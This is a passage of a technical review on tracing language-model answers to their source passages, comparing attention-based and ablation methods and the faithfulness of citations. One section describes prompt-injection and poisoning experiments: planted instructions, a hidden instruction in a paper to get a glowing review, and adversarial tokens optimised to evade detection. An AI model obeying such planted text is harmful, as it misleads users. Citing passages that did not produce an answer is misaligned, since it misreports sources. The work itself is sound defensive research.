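Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries (CNN DailyMail) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), with 400 examples from each. Averaged over the four datasets, AT2 did better than average attention and gradient size on both the drop in log-probability and the rank correlation. It did about as well as ContextCite's method did with many ablations. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly.

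AT2 worked about equally well whether it was trained on the task in question or on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions and answers. It also worked for whole sentences after training only on single tokens.

In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It answered "21 yards", then listed all three of his distances: 27, 21 and 25. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and the ablation method both highlighted words related to the statement.

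The most useful heads, those with the largest coefficients, were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This might explain why averaging works better in Llama, since an average over all layers would dilute a signal that comes mainly from a few of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

AT2 is also fast. Efficient implementations of attention don't store the weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them. Even then, it took less than half as long as one run of Llama-3.1-8B, and about an eighth as long as the backward pass needed for a gradient. ContextCite, at 32 runs or more, would take over 60 times as long as AT2. For these models and tasks, AT2 was both faster and more accurate than the gradient method it was compared with, though that method was a simple one without smoothing. This contrasts with Bastings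 and Filippova's argument that gradients take little more computation than attention and better show which inputs matter.

### Better answers from a shorter context

Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, only two of which contain the information needed to answer it. Models answer much better when they receive only those two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore had each model answer once, used AT2 to find the passages that had most influenced the answer, and had the model answer again from those passages alone.

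Using AT2 this way improved the F1 score on 4,000 HotpotQA questions more than using average attention or ContextCite's method with 32 ablations did. Apart from generating the second answer, it took less computation than one additional run of the model. AT2 was trained on HotpotQA itself for this experiment.

The gain shows that AT2 is useful, but it is an imperfect test of faithfulness. If an irrelevant passage misled the model, a faithful method should give that passage a high score and keep it, and the model would then probably repeat the mistake. A method that favoured relevant passages regardless of their influence could improve the answers more.

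### Attributing an answer to written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to trace the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B to sentences or single tokens in this reasoning and in any supplied text. They tested it on DROP, which requires reasoning about a passage, and Global Opinions QA, a set of survey questions. AT2 again did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as methods that use many ablations.

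In one example, the model had to say how important it is for a country's future that religious minorities can practise freely. Its answer mentioned "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". AT2 traced this statement to two places in the model's reasoning where the same phrase had appeared.

An attribution test that removes a passage can miss the original source, because it leaves the rest of the reasoning in place. Suppose a model reads "21 yards" in a match report, copies it into its reasoning and then uses it in the answer. Removing the report afterwards may hardly change the answer's probability, since the number is still in the reasoning. The report would get a low score even though the number came from it.

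One way around this is to attribute every step of the reasoning to the steps before it. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove one sentence or step at a time and measure the effect on all later ones. A reader could then follow the number from the answer to the reasoning and from there to the report. The computation required grows with the number of steps. To reduce it, Wei and colleagues also explored setting the attention weights on a step to zero in a single layer, which needs only one full run of the model followed by many calculations that each take much less compute.

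### Finding text that an attacker has planted

Planting text in the context allows a different test, because the experimenter knows which passages an attribution should find. Passages can also mislead a model outside experiments. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) mention in *TracLLM* that Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included a joke from Reddit.

TracLLM looks for the *K* most influential passages by elimination. With 200 passages and *K* = 5, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group by how it changes the answer's probability, and keeps the best five. It then splits these into ten groups of ten, and continues until each remaining group has one passage.

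The scores have to account for passages that support an answer only in combination. For example, a model needs two passages to answer whether Alice or Charlie is taller if one says that Alice is taller than Bob and the other says that Bob is taller than Charlie. A method that tests each passage by itself would miss both. TracLLM therefore adds each group of passages to many combinations of the other groups and averages only the largest effects, such as the top 20%.

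In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) replaced most of this repeated testing with attention weights. They started from the average attention over all heads and layers and tried to correct two problems with it.

Attention within a passage often concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, while the weights on the other tokens are noisy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses the heavily attended tokens to collect information about the sentence. A sink of this kind could be informative, unlike the opening marker, which comes before any of the text. AttnTrace therefore scores a passage by the average attention to its five most-attended tokens.

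The other problem is that several passages can compete for the same attention. If five tokens have identical keys, each gets the same weight, which can be at most 0.2. Wang and colleagues proved a more general limit for $m$ important tokens:

$$\alpha_{\max} \leq \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\left(-\|q\|\sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\right)}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much the keys vary, $q$ is the query and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. When $\lambda = 0$, the limit is $1/m$. If the keys vary a lot, the limit is close to 1 and rules out very little. In an experiment that held the total length constant, however, the highest weight on a planted passage fell as the number of planted passages rose.

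To reduce this competition, AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the passages, computes their scores without the others, and averages the results over 30 draws. With five planted passages among 50, each draw contains two of them on average.

### Accuracy and running time

The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the first three datasets, they took texts of 10,000 to 18,000 words and inserted, at five random places, an instruction to give a certain wrong answer. For the other three, they added five passages with false information to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages. Each method picked five passages, and the table gives the share of these that contained planted text.

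| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1–11 |
| Removing one passage | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 19–464 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2–5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 102–648 |
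| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 96–645 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1–4 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 6–44 |

AttnTrace was 15 to 19 times faster than TracLLM. It was slightly more accurate at finding planted instructions and 7 to 15 percentage points better at finding false information. AttnTrace gives every head the same weight, so a method can improve on average attention without selecting heads.

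But the test doesn't require attention. Testing each passage alone took less time and found planted instructions almost as well, because each copy was enough to produce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin, another method that scores passages independently, had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on these six datasets and took about one to two thirds as long as AttnTrace.

AttnTrace has a clearer advantage when the passages depend on each other. Wang and colleagues split malicious instructions into four pieces and scattered them through the text, so that the model had to combine them. AttnTrace's precision was between 0.78 and 0.84, compared with about 0.33 for RAGOrigin.

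Removing one passage at a time follows the usual definition of influence most closely, but it did very badly because other planted passages remained after each removal. The test therefore measures something other than each passage's individual effect.

### Why AT2 did worse on false information

AT2 was better than average attention at finding planted instructions but worse at finding false information. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2-7B, where AT2 scored 4 to 16 points higher on instructions and 0 to 5 points lower on false information. They suggest this is partly due to competition between passages and partly to coefficients that don't transfer between tasks.

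Competition affects both AT2 and average attention, so it can't easily explain why AT2 did worse. Poor transfer is a more likely explanation, since different heads may matter when a model follows an instruction than when it takes a fact from a passage. The finding that general training data worked as well as data from the task may not apply here, because that comparison used ordinary documents, and five passages written to promote the same false answer are unlike most of what AT2 would have seen in training.

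All six datasets involve generating text from a supplied context, but the best way to combine the attention weights still depends on the kind of passage the method has to find.

### Tracing one model's answer with another model's attention

Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide the models' attention weights. To trace answers from models such as GPT-5, Wang and colleagues gave the text and the answer to Llama-3.1-8B and used its attention instead. AttnTrace still found 92% of the instructions planted for GPT-5 on MuSiQue. Removing the five passages it picked reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

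Removing these passages showed that they influenced GPT-5. But Llama's attention weights show only which passages Llama connects with the answer, not what happened inside GPT-5. The method worked here because an instruction to give a certain answer is likely to affect both models in the same way. It might work less well when the models differ, for example if GPT-5 misread a sentence that Llama would read correctly.

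In another test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to be positive. AttnTrace used Llama's attention to rank the paper's more than 180 segments, and the one with the instruction came first. This took 36 seconds.

Wang and colleagues also tried to plant text that would control an answer without attracting attention. They optimised 20 extra tokens for both aims at once, using Llama-3.1-8B and the attention weights of a single layer. The attacks nearly always produced the wrong answer, but AttnTrace found the planted text in every successful attack. They had difficulty pushing the attention to this text below about three times the usual level for clean text.

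This result is more favourable to attention than the earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to have misleading weights. An attacker who can change only the input has much less freedom than someone who can retrain the model. However, the test used only 50 questions, with one planted passage at the end of each text.

### Newer methods and comparisons

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies an idea like AT2's to images. It uses each head's attention to predict how a model's written reasoning would change if the model could not attend to a region of the picture. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives 1,152 numbers for each region and stretch of reasoning. The training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct, so the method may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want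 to explain.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation that ablation requires. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate the effect of removing each passage, for all passages at once. If that number became small enough, AT2 would lose part of its advantage.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) independently compared ContextCite, TracLLM and two other methods, but not AT2 or AttnTrace. They measured whether the passages each method chose were sufficient and necessary for a correct answer. With Llama 3 8B, TracLLM's top-ranked passage alone provided 50% of the accuracy gain from the full context, and removing it eliminated 75% of the gain. Both figures were 38% for ContextCite.

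With the top three passages, ContextCite had a slightly higher combined score, 0.56 to 0.53. Most of these results are multiples of one eighth, so the underlying gain in accuracy was probably small and minor differences mean little. Trinh and colleagues also object that measures based on removing passages can underrate a passage when the model has already learned its contents.

### Does blocking attention make the test circular?

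ContextCite deletes sentences from the text, while AT2's training leaves them in place but blocks all attention to them in every layer and head. AT2 therefore uses attention weights to predict the effect of blocking attention, which could make its success seem guaranteed.

Testing attention-based tracing by blocking attention is less circular than it seems. In an ordinary transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so blocking all attention to a passage removes its influence as completely as deleting it would. The main difference is that later words keep their original positions. If the test guaranteed success for attention-based methods, average attention should also have worked well in Phi-3.5-mini, but it did not.

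Both kinds of removal may favour attention weights, because removing a token raises the weights on the others so that they still sum to 1. A token with a large weight can therefore have a large measured effect even if its value vector is close to zero. In the "great film" example from the first section, blocking the opening marker would raise the weights of "great" and "film" to 0.67 and 0.33. This would change the head's output from (0.77, 0.4) to (2.33, 1.33), although the marker had supplied only 7% of the original output.

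The HotpotQA experiment is a partial check, since the models wrote their second answers from texts that really lacked the other passages. The tests with planted text are another, because the right passages are known without ablation. AT2 did well at finding planted instructions but badly at finding false information, so its scores are more reliable for some kinds of influence than for others.

AT2 also has limits that better training wouldn't remove. It adds up a separate score for each passage, so it can't represent cases where two passages matter only together, as in the example of Alice, Bob and Charlie. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model computes its attention weights before it chooses a word, and no choice of coefficients can fix this.

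A large coefficient means that a head's attention helps predict the effect of removing text, but it doesn't prove that the information passed through that head. A head could attend to the right passage while other heads passed the information on, and AT2 would still give it a large coefficient. Masking the heads with the largest coefficients, as Wu and colleagues did with retrieval heads, would help show whether the model depends on them.

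## When a cited passage did not produce the answer

The attribution methods in the previous section are meant to identify the passages that most influenced an answer. But a model can answer from parametric memory, and a passage containing the same answer may get a citation or a high attention weight even if the model didn't need it. Experiments suggest that this happens fairly often, and that neither citations nor attention weights reliably reveal it.

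### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced it.

They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and attaches a citation afterwards, as in the first section's example about the capital of Germany. Such a citation can also be wrong, for example if the model cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it mentions Berlin.

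Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. First, changing the relevant fact in the cited passage should make the model change its statement or reach it in another way, such as from memory. Second, adding irrelevant text should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

They tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had written with a citation, added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

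The 57% figure comes from one model tested under a condition meant to provoke the error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) wrongly gives it as an upper figure for current systems.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and checked how often the model cited the same passages without the added words. With the added words, the model cited passages it had already cited elsewhere somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without them, it cited these passages in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages the model already cited. The high rate therefore does not show that the added words caused the citations.

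Without added words, the model essentially never switched to citing a passage it had not cited before. Adding four words to such a passage raised the rate to between 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and to 2.9% on one based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

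They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for information, with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse.

The test shows that a few matching words can be enough to change which passage a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage could be following the instruction to cite its source text, since the added words are in that passage. The test also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read it in the Ledger article and then attached the wrong number.

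### How a model decides to add a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the mechanism behind citations. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. In their example, the question asks for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document says that it is Kampala.

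They then copied internal vectors from one run into the other. Let $D$ be the model's preference for the opening bracket of a citation over a full stop. The effect of copying a vector from the run with the relevant document into the other run is

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{after copying}} - D_{\text{irrelevant document}}}{D_{\text{relevant document}} - D_{\text{irrelevant document}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the copied vector fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

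The process seems to begin by matching names. In the first layer, the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, adds information to the vector for "Uganda" in the document. Later layers pass this information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping only the vector for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour.

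Many heads and feed-forward blocks in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model seems to cite only when several conditions are met. Components in later layers, including a head in layer 24, push the output towards the citation marker rather than the full stop.

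Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering. The vector at the answer itself was not among the most decisive, though they had expected it to be central to the decision. This evidence is not entirely clear, because they also report a cluster of effects at the last tokens of the answer.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. Multiplying the outputs of the relevant components by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. On HotpotQA, however, amplifying the same components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the processes behind citing and answering probably overlap. The share of HotpotQA answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

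Van Dort and Heuss studied only one model. They searched for components using short prompts with one document and a single sentence template, and did not trace how the model produces the answer. Their relevant and irrelevant documents differ mainly in the names, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that only matches names from one that also checks the content. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. They also changed the outputs of heads without examining the attention weights, so the results don't show which words those heads attended to.

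### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers come from memory. They selected answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then changed that number everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it gave the original one.

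For example, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages they gave Qwen2.5-7B. The model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. But when they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967.

The table shows the results for 800 questions per model, leaving out answers that gave neither number or that Abbas and colleagues could not classify.

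| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more, although Llama-3.1-8B did so more than a Qwen model almost twice its size. The two smallest models often ignored the citation format, but the others cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence of where an answer came from.

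The rates depend on how far Abbas and colleagues moved the date:

| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the table above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Small mistakes in the method can also change the measured rate. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a heading. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

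About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers repeated the false date from the altered passage but also gave the true date and included a note that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

These percentages do not measure how many ordinary answers come from memory. A model that rejects a wildly wrong date may have relied on the passage when the passage gave the right one. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe their measure as resistance to contradictory evidence.

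The opposite error is probably more common. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. With the original passages, either memory or the text would have been enough to give the right number, so the experiment can't show which one the model used, or whether it used both.

### Detecting answers from memory

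Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify the memory answers without changing any facts. They compared ten methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random memory answer as more suspicious than a random passage answer (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the passages support the claim | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Removing one passage at a time (largest effect) | 0.54 to 0.67 |
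| Comparing probabilities for the whole sentence, with and without passages | 0.60 to 0.73 |
| Comparing the model's uncertainty at the disputed number, with and without passages | 0.70 to 0.88 |

The check for support used a separate model that judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues argue that it failed because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail on ordinary documents, where the passage does support the answer.

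It doesn't explain this experiment's result, however, because the altered passages contradicted the memory answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory answers cited a passage containing the number in the answer, whereas 96.5% of the answers that came from the cited passage did. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The failure therefore seems to come mainly from the checking model, which did not detect a changed date.

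Removing one passage at a time is a poor way to find which passage produced an answer, since other passages may contain the same information. One test of ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B gave an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing.

None of the ten methods reads attention weights, though Abbas and colleagues say that methods that do might capture information missing from the output probabilities. AT2 might not do much better than removal, since it is trained to predict the effects of blocking text, but this comparison did not include it.

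The best method still falls short because it mostly detects whether the model already knew the answer. The model's probabilities and uncertainty at the number gave almost no information when the passages were present, and the useful signal came from running the model without them. Among the claims Qwen2.5-7B did know, the AUROC of the best signal fell to 0.65. At most 45% of the flagged answers came from memory at any setting, so most warnings based on this method would be wrong.

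### Attention when the model answers from memory

*The Deterministic Horizon* argues that attention weights can't detect post-rationalised citations because the answer correlates with the cited passage whether or not the passage produced it. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for this in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*.

The researchers made two sets of 1,000 factual questions with short passages. To make the model answer from the text, they replaced the right answer in the passage with a similar one, for example changing "Seattle" to "New York" in a sentence about the Space Needle. To make it answer from memory, they replaced the right answer with something that could not be an answer, such as a dash.

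They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with outputs from a run on unrelated text. In three models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, replacing about 10 heads was enough to make an answer drawn from the passage very unlikely. When the answer came from memory, they had to replace more than 30, and feed-forward blocks were consistently important too. The most important heads in the two cases overlapped little. This fits Gema and colleagues' finding that models can still recall well-known facts when their retrieval heads are masked.

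In each model, one attention head attended mostly to the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues used this head to trace answers to their sources, and it did better than gradients or asking the model to name its source. But when the model answered from memory, the head still attended strongly to where the answer had been. Suppose a dash replaced "Seattle" in a sentence about the Space Needle, and the model answered "Seattle" from memory. A heat map of this head could highlight the dash, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the sentence had produced the answer.

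The amount of attention did matter in other heads. When Basu and colleagues increased attention to the relevant place in the passage in several important layers, the model switched its answer to the text in the passage for 92% of the questions. A head can therefore find the relevant place without determining the answer, even though increasing attention to that place in other parts of the network can change the answer.

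A dash is an unusual replacement, and the head may have attended to it because an answer so clearly belonged there. But the head would presumably have been at least as likely to attend to "Seattle" if the passage had contained it.

Wu and colleagues had found that retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token when a model invented an answer in the needle test. This is compatible with Basu and colleagues' finding, because the heads in the needle test had probably failed to find the relevant sentence in a long text, whereas Basu and colleagues used short passages on the right topic. Attention to the first token may show when a head found nothing relevant, but not when it found the right sentence and the model answered from memory anyway.

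### Other internal signals

Hidden states may contain more information about the answer's source. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden states in questions where a passage contradicted the model's memory. It did not examine attention weights.

For each question, they ran the model with a passage that agreed with its memory and with one edited to give a different answer. They subtracted the two hidden states at the last position of the prompt that both versions shared:

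$$\delta_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{conflicting}} - h_\ell^{\text{agreeing}},$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the conflicting passage for 75 questions and its memory for 37. The length of $\delta$ predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite.

The high figure is not very surprising. A model that follows the passage will give different answers in the two runs, so its hidden states should differ more than those of a model that will give the same answer twice. A score based directly on the probabilities of the two answers did even better, at 0.99.

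Yu and colleagues also found the main direction in which the hidden states changed. It predicted the model's choice poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. But in a separate set of 110 questions that Llama had answered from memory, pushing the hidden state along this direction made the model switch to the passage's answer in 24. Pushing the middle or late layers changed the model's preference considerably, while pushing the early layers had no clear effect. A signal that predicts an answer's source well can therefore differ from one that controls it well.

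These results depend on a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. Yu and colleagues stress that the results don't identify the source of an answer when the two agree, which is when a misleading citation is hardest to notice. They argue that two models could give the same answers to the same questions and passages, one from memory and the other from the text, so no calculation on the questions, passages and answers alone could tell them apart. This doesn't rule out a reliable signal inside the model, but their experiments don't provide one for cases where passage and memory agree.

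### No score for "none of these"

Attention-based attribution ranks passages, so some passage always comes first. Suppose passages A, B and C receive 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02 of the attention, and the rest goes to the opening marker, the question and the answer so far. A receives 60% of the attention to passages, the same share it would receive if the weights were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, although the passages would then receive ten times as much attention in total.

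Because attention weights must sum to 1, they have no natural value that would mean none of the passages mattered. Most heads put much of their weight on the opening marker, so a low total across the passages is normal even when the model uses one of them. Basu and colleagues also found strong attention to a passage that the model did not use for its answer, so a high total isn't conclusive evidence of use.

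AT2's scores don't have to sum to 1, but its training only makes them correlate with the effects of blocking text. Doubling every score would leave that correlation unchanged, so a given score doesn't represent a fixed amount of influence. Methods that remove text can give every passage a score near zero, which can happen when the model answers from memory, but also when several passages contain the same fact.

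The first step in tracing an answer is to run the model without the passages. If the answer disappears, it depended on something in them, and attention can help identify which passage. If the answer stays the same, the passage with the most attention may only agree with what the model could already produce without it. In Abbas and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B, about half of the claims stayed the same without the passages.
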